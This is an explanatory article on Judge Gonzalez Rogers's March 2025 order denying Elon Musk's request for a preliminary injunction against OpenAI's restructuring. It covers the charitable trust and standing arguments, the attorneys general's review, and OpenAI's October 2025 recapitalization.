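# The March 2025 ruling that refused Elon Musk an injunction against OpenAI's restructuring

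## What Musk asked the court to stop

On 4 March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, declined to stop OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from moving toward a for-profit structure. Elon Musk had asked her to block the move until his lawsuit against the company was over. He had co-founded OpenAI as a charity and given it more than $44 million, and he argued that the money came with a binding condition that OpenAI remain a charity. The judge decided that he had not shown enough to justify an injunction, but she offered him an early trial.

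### OpenAI before 2025

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and several others set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Musk co-chaired the board with Altman. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) alleges that he gave over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, and kept contributing until September 2020. (Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024.) The *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records as undisputed that he gave more than $44 million in total. OpenAI (2024) says it received $137 million in cash donations overall, less than a third of it from Musk.

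In 2017 the founders fell out over money and control. Altman and Brockman proposed a for-profit structure, and on 20 September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI has since released emails that complicate this account. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) report in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* that Musk had himself sought to be chief executive, and that two co-founders feared he would hold too much power. Musk left the board on 21 February 2018.

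OpenAI launched a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 because it expected to need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote on management (Fortune, 2025), and the nonprofit's board kept ultimate control. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion. In November 2023 the board briefly ousted Altman, which showed investors how far its interests could diverge from theirs.

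The conversion at issue in the lawsuit is a plan OpenAI published on 27 December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, while the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". OpenAI's reason was that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI did not explicitly say in the post that the nonprofit would give up control, but that is the natural reading, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, also read it as a plan for an entirely separate nonprofit.

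### From five claims to twenty-six

Musk first sued in a California state court in San Francisco, on 29 February 2024. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) made five claims, the first of which was breach of what he called the "Founding Agreement". Under this agreement, he said, OpenAI would be a nonprofit, would develop artificial general intelligence (AI with a human-like range of abilities) for humanity's benefit, and would share its technology openly unless safety weighed against it. He said the founders had recorded these terms in the certificate of incorporation, among other places.

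He dropped that suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing. The dismissal was without prejudice, which left him free to sue again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024). He sued again in federal court on 5 August. The federal *Complaint* put fraud and racketeering ahead of contract, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken their promises and deceived him into donating.

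Musk's complaint grew again when he amended it on 14 November 2024, from 15 claims in 83 pages to 26 claims in 107, according to *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (Blumberg and Burnson, 2024). Breach of charitable trust was the 20th claim. Zilis and xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023, joined as plaintiffs. The new defendants included Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had also sat on OpenAI's board; and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive. Musk also named California's attorney general, who had not responded to a request to join as a plaintiff.

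Adding xAI to the suit had a drawback, because Musk was now suing as both a wronged donor and a competitor, and OpenAI had already accused him of using the courts "for his own competitive advantage".

### The four requests

The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a disputed action until the court has decided the case. The court's stamp on Musk and Zilis (2024), *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, is dated 29 November, and OpenAI (2026) gives the same date in a later filing. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) places the motion in December 2024. The November date is four weeks before OpenAI published its plan, so Musk was relying on earlier news, including a two-year deadline for completing the conversion.

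The plaintiffs wanted the judge to bar the defendants from four kinds of conduct while the case was running:

1. Making or enforcing agreements that keep investors from funding OpenAI's competitors. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI, acting with Microsoft, had imposed this condition in its October 2024 funding round. They called it a group boycott in breach of the Sherman Act, a federal antitrust law.
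2. Sharing directors with Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information that such links had provided. The Clayton Act, another antitrust law, restricts people from serving on the boards of two competitors. Hoffman had sat on both boards until March 2023, and Templeton had been a non-voting observer at OpenAI until July 2024.
3. Furthering the conversion of the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets, including intellectual property. This request rested on the trust claim: Musk's claim that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations.
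4. Causing the nonprofit to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Musk and Zilis brought this self-dealing claim on OpenAI's behalf. Their examples included deals with the chip company Rain AI and with Reddit, in both of which, they alleged, Altman had a stake.

The last request covered more than side deals. Read literally, it would have barred the nonprofit from doing business with its own for-profit subsidiary, because Microsoft, a defendant, held a large stake in it. Musk's lawyers also wrote that the order should stop the for-profit entities from accepting further funding. Elsewhere in the motion, they described the burden on OpenAI as "some delay" in its restructuring, which is hard to reconcile with a halt to new investment.

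### What he had to show

A party seeking a preliminary injunction must ordinarily show four things, known as the Winter factors after a 2008 Supreme Court decision. It must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. The balance of equities, which compares the hardship to each side, must favour it, and the order must serve the public interest.

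The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California, also lets a plaintiff who cannot show likely success instead raise "serious questions going to the merits", provided that the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Judges call this a sliding scale, because a stronger showing on one element can offset a weaker showing on another. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable injury is likely and that the order is in the public interest. Musk argued that he met both tests.

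Musk's lawyers argued that the conversion would be practically impossible to undo, because each funding round would add investors whose stakes a court would have to unwind if it later ruled for Musk. They cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion enterprise with 1,200 investors, which took nearly ten years and $155 million to untangle. They also argued that OpenAI was spending so fast that it might be unable to pay damages, and that xAI would lose capital at a formative moment for the industry. This last argument concerned a rival's prospects and had little to do with protecting a charity.

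The trust claim depended on Musk having created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use property only for the charitable purpose for which someone, called the settlor, gave it. Under the California definition that Musk's lawyers quoted, a trust "arises from a manifestation of intention to create that relationship". They said Musk had shown that intention no later than his email of 20 September 2017. This was a difficulty because he had already given much of the money by then. They counted at least $10.275 million in later gifts. For the earlier donations, they relied on promises they said Altman had made from 2015 onward.

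Musk also needed standing, the right to bring his claim to court. When he first sued, the law professor Brakman Reiser told Fortune (2024) that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring that type of suit. Musk relied on a 2005 California appeal concerning a donor who had given $1 million for a chair at UCLA's medical school. The court let the donor sue to enforce the conditions of the gift, and added that it would have allowed the suit even if the gift had created a trust. Musk's lawyers saw no material difference between the two cases. But UCLA had accepted the donor's conditions, while the parties in Musk's case disputed whether OpenAI had accepted any from him.

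### The hearing of 4 February 2025

The court had scheduled the hearing for January but postponed it after Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said a wildfire had destroyed his house. OpenAI opposed the motion, arguing that the order would "debilitate" its business and benefit Musk and xAI.

Gonzalez Rogers began by asking Toberoff when he would be ready for trial. She said she rarely granted preliminary injunctions and had last done so in 2020, in Epic Games' case against Apple, which went to trial within eight months. She found Musk's requests too broad, saying the proposed wording "would effectively have me running the business". She also wondered why anyone would give $45 million, the rounded figure used in court, without a written contract. Toberoff replied that Musk and Altman had been close and that their emails and texts made the terms clear. Gonzalez Rogers said it was "just a lot of money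 to do on a handshake".

The judge was blunter about irreparable harm. She called Musk's claim of it "a stretch" and described the dispute as "billionaires versus billionaires". Law360 reported that she made the remark during an exchange about access to investors and pointed out that Musk had already raised $11 billion. Her doubt therefore applied more directly to xAI's funding than to what would happen to charitable assets.

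The judge also questioned why a Microsoft executive had sat in on OpenAI's board meetings. When Toberoff asked why Altman had not denied the alleged investor restrictions under oath, she agreed that the question was fair and ordered OpenAI to file a declaration by the end of the week, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025).

The judge was unsure about the antitrust claims but thought the state-law claims, which included the trust claim, were likely plausible. "Something is going to trial in this case," she said. Ortutay and O'Brien report that she expected the trial no earlier than June 2026, and more likely in early 2027.

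## How the judge reasoned on 4 March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers ruled four weeks after the hearing and denied all four requests. In her 16-page order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the relief "extraordinary and rarely granted", because Musk was in effect asking to win before trial on "a cursory record". Three requests failed for lack of standing or evidence. The request to stop the conversion came much closer to succeeding, and almost all later argument about the order concerns that request.

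### The three requests that failed outright

Musk and xAI wanted to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had no standing to ask for this, because any injury was xAI's and his lawyer had confirmed that he was not treating the two as one. That left xAI, which had little evidence. She gave little weight to its three news articles because they were hearsay, and she disregarded the declarations it filed with its reply brief, which came too late for OpenAI to answer. No investor had given a declaration. Altman, in the statement she had ordered at the hearing, denied that there was a ban but said certain investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. The judge also noted that xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors, which made irreparable harm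 hard to show.

The request about shared directors failed because Hoffman and Templeton had both given up their seats at least four months before the plaintiffs added the claim. Musk's lawyers relied on the rule that a defendant cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping the disputed conduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that this rule only preserves a case that was live when the plaintiff filed it. As evidence that the links might resume, the plaintiffs offered little more than interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving.

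Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code limits who can sue over self-dealing to the attorney general, the corporation, its members, directors and officers, and people with "relator" status (the attorney general's permission to sue). Musk and Zilis were at most former members. They had asked for relator status and received no answer.

The judge dismissed the self-dealing and shared-director claims. She also dismissed Musk's part of the investor claim, but xAI's part survived, and she called its prospects "debatable". *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) incorrectly reported that she had dismissed the whole investor claim.

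### Whether the donations created a trust

For the trust claim, Gonzalez Rogers started from *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 appeal that Musk's lawyers had cited. In that case, Vogel (2005) explained that a donor can restrict a gift in two ways. With a conditional gift, the recipient owns the property but forfeits it if they break the condition. With a charitable trust, the recipient has an enforceable duty to use the property for the stated purpose. California courts favor the trust reading when the wording is ambiguous, partly because forfeiture is harsh and partly because donors usually want their purpose carried out.

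I​n practice this preference did little for Musk. It tells a court how to classify a gift that came with terms, and OpenAI disputed that his gifts had come with any. The donor in the UCLA case had a signed agreement that specified the chairholder's qualifications, required annual accounts and named another medical school to receive the money if UCLA defaulted. Even then, the appeal court found a conditional contract and no trust. For Musk's gifts of more than $44 million, Gonzalez Rogers wrote, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". (She later put the total at about $38 million, in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.)

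Musk relied on emails instead. The judge listed these:

- **June 2015:** Altman described plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all."
- **December 2015:** Musk congratulated the founders and told them "we have right on our side".
- **February 2016:** Musk told Altman to do whatever it took to hire the best people, because Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".
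- **March 2016:** Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims. Musk replied, "Sounds good."
- **April 2016:** Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would not be "controlled by any one company or person".
- **August 2017:** Zilis described the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing. Musk replied, "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."
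- **September 2017:** Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman said he remained enthusiastic about it.

Musk also submitted his posts on X from 2023 and 2024, but he wrote those years after his last donation.

The 2015 and 2016 emails are good evidence that the founders shared a charitable purpose, but none of the passages the judge quoted from those years attaches a condition to a gift. The September 2017 exchange is Musk's best evidence because it connects his money to the nonprofit form, though Altman's reply is vague. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, asked in Meyer's article whether it gave Musk a valid claim or was only "an illusory promise", one that commits the speaker to nothing.

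Gonzalez Rogers weighed the emails against evidence implying that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She described that evidence in one sentence and did not quote it. The evidence matters because a donor who was considering a for-profit is less likely to have meant his gifts to rule one out.

The judge thought the emails were "highly suggestive", and she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's donations on these terms. But the emails did not meet the "high burden" for a preliminary injunction, and she called Musk's likelihood of success "a toss-up".

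Her account of the law here is thin. Under Vogel, a charitable trust requires a settlor who shows an intention to create it, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers did not go through these elements. She asked whether Musk's emails and posts amounted to "an actual contract or charitable trust", although a contract requires agreement between two parties and a trust depends mainly on what the donor intended. She also did not discuss whether gifts made after September 2017 might support a stronger claim than earlier ones.

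### The other three factors

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the remaining Winter factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". She then considered each of them, assuming that Musk's donations had created a trust.

On the public interest, the judge considered OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which committed the company to exclusively charitable or educational purposes, to technology that would benefit the public, and to open-sourcing it "when applicable". She wrote that the public would benefit from an injunction if a transfer to a for-profit structure put any of these commitments at risk.

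The judge said the balance of equities would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs" if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it. Altman and Brockman had said they did not intend to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in keeping OpenAI's corporate form unchanged "as long as the process proceeds in an expedited manner". An injunction lasting until a trial in 2027 might therefore have seemed less fair to her.

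Irreparable harm is the weakest part of her analysis. Musk's side had argued that donors' tax deductions were a public subsidy to a charity, and that moving the resulting technology into for-profit companies abused that subsidy. The judge agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law expert at UCLA, was unconvinced. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded two days after the ruling, she told the host, Rob Wiblin, that it was odd for Musk to complain about a deduction he had received himself. She thought only the tax authorities could really pursue that. A charity's larger tax benefit is paying no tax on its income, but as far as she knew OpenAI had made little or no income to exempt, and its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on any commercial profits.

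The judge's reasoning about irreparable harm has two further problems. Lost tax revenue is a financial loss, and harm that money can repair is not usually irreparable. The test she had set out also requires likely harm to the plaintiff, but she described harm to the public. She could have relied on Musk's more practical argument that a completed conversion would be very hard to undo, but she did not mention it here.

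### The $97.375 billion offer

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion on behalf of a group of investors. The offer complicated Musk's argument about harm. OpenAI asked the judge to add the letter to the record. Its lawyers argued that the offer was inconsistent with the trust claim, because Musk apparently objected to any transfer of the assets except one to himself. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant".

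In footnote 10, Gonzalez Rogers admitted the letter but said she did not need to consider it, since Musk had already failed to meet his burden. She added that "it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". If she meant harm to the public, this is hard to reconcile with her main text, because Musk's willingness to buy the assets does not change what the public would lose. The remark makes more sense as a comment on Musk's own injury, since he could hardly claim that a sale of the charity's assets would harm him irreparably while offering to buy them.

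Meyer pointed out that, outside the lawsuit, the offer also gave the state attorneys general a benchmark: if the nonprofit received less than $97.4 billion for what it gave up, they could argue that the restructuring was against the public interest. Musk later said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. OpenAI rejected the offer.

### Why a toss-up was not enough

A toss-up sounds like a "serious question", which Musk and Zilis had listed as a separate ground for an injunction. Gonzalez Rogers described this alternative test near the start of the March 2025 order, including an appeals-court formula that sets the minimum at "questions serious enough to require litigation". The trust claim seems to meet that minimum, since she offered to hold a trial on it. But she never applied the test to the claim, and denied the request, writing only that Musk had not shown he was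 likely to succeed.

The most likely explanation is that the other factors were too uncertain to help Musk. Even the alternative test depends on hardship and irreparable injury, and the judge had found these only on the assumption that a trust existed, which she considered about as likely as not. If there was no trust, an injunction would have delayed OpenAI's restructuring for no good reason. Footnote 10 may also have counted against Musk, and an early trial would reduce the harm to him from waiting.

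This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because a plaintiff's hardship nearly always depends on having the disputed right. If doubt about the right also reduces the weight of the hardship, the serious-questions test will rarely help plaintiffs with uncertain cases, whom it is meant to help. The judge did not address this problem, though she may have had a good answer to it.

### Musk's standing as a settlor

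OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to enforce a trust even if there was one. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in footnote 11. Musk had held no position at OpenAI for years, so his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She compared two editions of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law. California's Supreme Court had relied on the second edition in 1964, when it allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue. The third edition expressly allows settlors, the people who create trusts, to sue as well. Citing "the modern trend in that direction", she found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for the purposes of the motion and refused to dismiss the claim on this ground.

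The California authority for letting a donor enforce a charitable trust was weaker than Musk's lawyers had suggested. The UCLA court did write that a donor could do so, but Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* describes that passage as dicta, meaning a remark the court did not need in deciding the case. Gonzalez Rogers nonetheless saw no reason to disturb her finding in her January 2026 order.

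If Musk's donations had not created a trust, he was not a settlor, and he would lose both the claim and this basis for standing. This helps explain some of the later confusion.

### The offer of an early trial

Although she denied the injunction, Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the trust claim in the fall of 2025, possibly together with the related contract claims, and to put everything else on hold. She did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, so the offer would bring the trust claim forward by more than a year. She cited the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred".

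The judge's offer of a trial came with conditions. She told the parties to discuss it and file a joint statement by 14 March, before a conference on 21 March. She set the trial date later.

### The dispute over what the order meant

Both sides welcomed the ruling. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*, quoted Toberoff as looking forward to a jury trial. In a post on 14 March, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the decision and denied that it was planning any "conversion" of the nonprofit, which it said would continue to exist and own a significant stake in the new PBC. OpenAI did not say in the post whether the nonprofit would keep control.

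Several legal experts doubted that the ruling was much of a victory for OpenAI. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the judge saw "potential merit in Musk's claim" but needed more evidence. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, calling the ruling "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to proceed quickly. Dorff also thought OpenAI would struggle on the merits. He said a nonprofit can normally change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, as when the March of Dimes moved on from polio after the disease was effectively eradicated. OpenAI's purpose of developing AI safely for humanity was far from defunct.

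Lovely argued that the judge was unsure whether Musk had standing but had "essentially" written that an injunction would be justified if he did. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that with standing, Musk's chance of winning was "definitely over 75%". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin also took the toss-up to be about standing and described the judge as very sympathetic to Musk on the rest.

An online commenter, who was not a lawyer, disputed the claim that "a judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct". The commenter argued that the toss-up was about whether a trust existed at all, which is a question about the merits. Footnote 11 was hard to reconcile with the idea that standing was the main obstacle. The commenter also distinguished the objection that the conversion broke a promise to Musk from the objection that it was inconsistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose.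 Only the first was before the court. On this view, the judge's remarks about the public interest meant that if OpenAI had promised not to convert, there would be nothing wrong with making it keep that promise until trial.

The commenter is right about standing. Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient and still denied the injunction, so she did not deny it for lack of standing. The 75% estimate therefore has no basis in the order. The only odds she gave were on whether a trust existed, which she called a toss-up. Even if one did, Musk would still have had to prove its terms and show that OpenAI's plan breached them, and she decided neither point. She also did not consider whether he had sued in time.

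The commenter is also mostly right about the public-interest remarks, since the judge said outright that these factors depended on a trust. But she was less neutral than the commenter suggests. She did not have to offer an early trial, and she justified it by citing the harm an unlawful conversion could do. The text best fits Grundfest's reading that the judge thought the claim might succeed and wanted the evidence tested before the conversion went too far.

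Some commentators also suspected that the order was a message to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could challenge the conversion without relying on Musk's donations. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that this was "a very plausible reading". Lovely wrote that the judge had "repeatedly emphasized" the standing of the attorneys general, but the order does not support this. The judge discussed the California attorney general's powers only in connection with self-dealing and did not mention Delaware's attorney general.

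Chan Loui made a better argument when she said that OpenAI held its assets for charitable purposes because of its commitments to the public, regardless of what it had promised Musk. This argument did not depend on guessing the judge's motives. She said an attorney general could enforce those commitments even if Musk lost. If neither Musk nor an attorney general enforced them, she thought the court might appoint another party to represent the public, though courts rarely do this.

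## How OpenAI restructured without an injunction in its way

The March 2025 order left OpenAI free to restructure, but a trial was coming and two state attorneys general were reviewing the plan. OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025, six months before the trial began. By then it had dropped the most disputed part of the plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

### The trial date and the investors' deadlines

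Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said on the day of the ruling that "we intend to accept the Court's offer" of an early trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Ten days later Musk and OpenAI jointly proposed a trial in December 2025, as Tong and Nair (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*. The two sides left open whether a jury or the judge would decide the case.

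At a hearing on 4 April, Gonzalez Rogers set the trial for March 2026 instead. Nayak and Metz, in *Musk-Altman fight over OpenAI overhaul set for March trial*, give the date as 16 March, but MLex's *Musk US claims against Microsoft, OpenAI to go to trial* (2025) gives 30 March, citing an official document released five days later. The judge also stayed (put on hold) the antitrust claims, indefinitely according to Atkins (2025) in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. The trust and contract claims would go first.

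It is unclear who wanted the later trial date. McKay wrote in *Musk v. OpenAI Legal Battle Pushed to 2026* that both sides agreed to it, and quoted OpenAI's lawyer telling the judge "we're happy to accommodate more time" for expert testimony. That sounds like going along with a delay, but it doesn't show who proposed it. At the February hearing, Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, had suggested a trial in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Law360. So there is little sign that OpenAI forced the delay on Musk, even if the delay suited it.

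It suited OpenAI because its investors had tied funding to a restructuring. In the week of the April hearing, OpenAI finalized a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Nayak and Metz. McKay put the amount at risk at $20 billion. The $6.6 billion round of October 2024 also depended on a restructuring. Musk's motion cited a two-year deadline, which would have fallen in about October 2026 if counted from that round.

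A December trial would have fallen just before SoftBank's deadline, when a loss, or even a wait for the verdict, might have cost OpenAI at least $10 billion. A March trial let OpenAI finish restructuring before the trial. Nayak and Metz noted this possibility at the time, and thought a firm trial date could affect which structure OpenAI's board chose.

### The two attorneys general

The attorneys general had a stronger legal position than Musk. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore did not need to show that Musk's donations had created a trust.

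Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, seven weeks before Musk asked for an injunction. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. She also filed a brief in Musk's case to tell the court about her review.

Musk had named Bonta as a defendant in the lawsuit, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it. On 15 April 2025, Bonta's office also refused Musk the relator status he needed to sue over self-dealing. Bonta was still reviewing OpenAI's plan himself, so neither step was an endorsement of it.

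SoftBank's deadline probably gave both officials more leverage, because OpenAI wanted to close by the end of the year and a lawsuit from either state could have made that impossible.

### Pressure from outside

Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. The judge accepted the brief but denied the request, and much of the campaign against the conversion then turned to the attorneys general, who could still act before the trial.

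On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have OpenAI's charitable assets properly valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI.

The same week, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They argued that the nonprofit's control of the business had been "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and had helped it attract staff. The employees meant this as a reason to keep OpenAI's 2019 structure, but OpenAI later quoted the passage to Bonta as evidence that the structure had worked well.

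Later in April, the Not For Private Gain campaign sent an open letter to both attorneys general. ProMarket (2025) summarizes the letter's main warnings: the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove safeguards that held the company to that purpose, and OpenAI had not explained how the plan would advance it.

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote that OpenAI had decided this after listening to civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. Altman gave the same reason in a letter to employees. Neither mentioned Musk's lawsuit.

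OpenAI kept most of the rest of its plan. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC, and investors would get ordinary shares with uncapped returns. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. He also said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users, and might eventually need trillions.

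The investors seem to have accepted the change. Tong and Nair had reported in March that both funding rounds depended on removing the nonprofit's control. But Altman said the new plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Either the investors waived that condition or they had cared more about getting conventional shares.

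OpenAI's lawyers gave more detail on 15 May, when they answered the coalition's petition. According to their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The lawyers said many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and that the money it had raised was "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

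The lawyers cited the reversal to reject most of the petition. They argued that Bonta had no conversion to stop and no sale of control to value, so Musk's $97.4 billion offer was irrelevant as a benchmark. This is a reasonable answer about control, but a valuation was still needed. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps. It was now going to exchange that right for a fixed share of the company, and someone had to decide how large a share was fair.

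Toberoff said on the day of the announcement that Musk's lawsuit would continue, and on 22 May Musk filed an amended complaint that still accused OpenAI of tricking him into donating, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The reversal did little to address that claim. Musk also objected to what OpenAI had done since 2019, when it began taking Microsoft's money, and to the for-profit business itself, whether or not a nonprofit controlled it.

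### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft still had to agree on terms. On 11 September, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the two companies had signed a non-binding memorandum. In late October, SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that the restructuring went through, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring a few days later.

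The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing:

- **OpenAI Foundation:** 26%, worth about $130 billion.
- **Microsoft:** roughly 27%.
- **Current and former employees and other investors:** 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price, the more shares it receives. The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old claim on very large profits, but the Foundation must now share those profits with every other shareholder.

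The main differences from the earlier structures are as follows:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of the business** | The nonprofit's board | The PBC | The Foundation, through its power over the PBC's board |
| **Nonprofit's financial interest** | A capped stake, plus all profits above the caps | Shares in the PBC | 26% of the PBC, plus the warrant |
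| **Other investors' returns** | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

PYMNTS reported that Taylor had called the May plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. He was right about control, but the resulting financial structure was much closer to the December 2024 plan.

Jennings announced on the day of the closing that she would not object. She had obtained several commitments in return, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists:

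- **Control:** The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. This is a substantial change, because a PBC's directors must normally weigh shareholders' interests as well.
- **Power to stop a release:** The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
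- **Separate directors:** The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, though he can observe its meetings. The nonprofit must have a second director outside the PBC's board within a year.
- **Access:** The nonprofit can use the PBC's research, models and staff to advance its mission.
- **Notice:** OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

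Bonta set out California's terms in a memorandum with OpenAI and did not oppose the deal either. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* says both states obtained promises on safety and oversight.

The written conditions are strong, but much depends on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule the company. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, including Altman, its chief executive. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board's removal of Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, but he returned within days and the board's membership changed. The requirement to notify Jennings gives her time to react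 to a change in governance, but not a veto.

The Foundation's holdings have since grown in value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported in December that they were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants during 2025, far less than the $25 billion Taylor (2025) pledged in *Built to benefit everyone*, though he made that pledge only two months before the year ended. The 26% and 27% stakes were measured at closing, and any shares OpenAI has issued since would have diluted them.

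### Whether the order caused the reversal

The people who negotiated the change credited the attorneys general. OpenAI did so in May, and in October Taylor wrote that it had made "several changes" as a result of the talks. The Delaware Department of Justice said the May announcement had followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. None of these statements mentions the March 2025 order, and neither does OpenAI's letter of 15 May, which discusses Musk's lawsuit at some length.

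That silence is weak evidence, because OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and had no reason to credit his lawsuit, while Jennings had an obvious reason to credit her own office. Still, both sides of the negotiation gave the same explanation, and the attorneys general had the power to make OpenAI change its plans.

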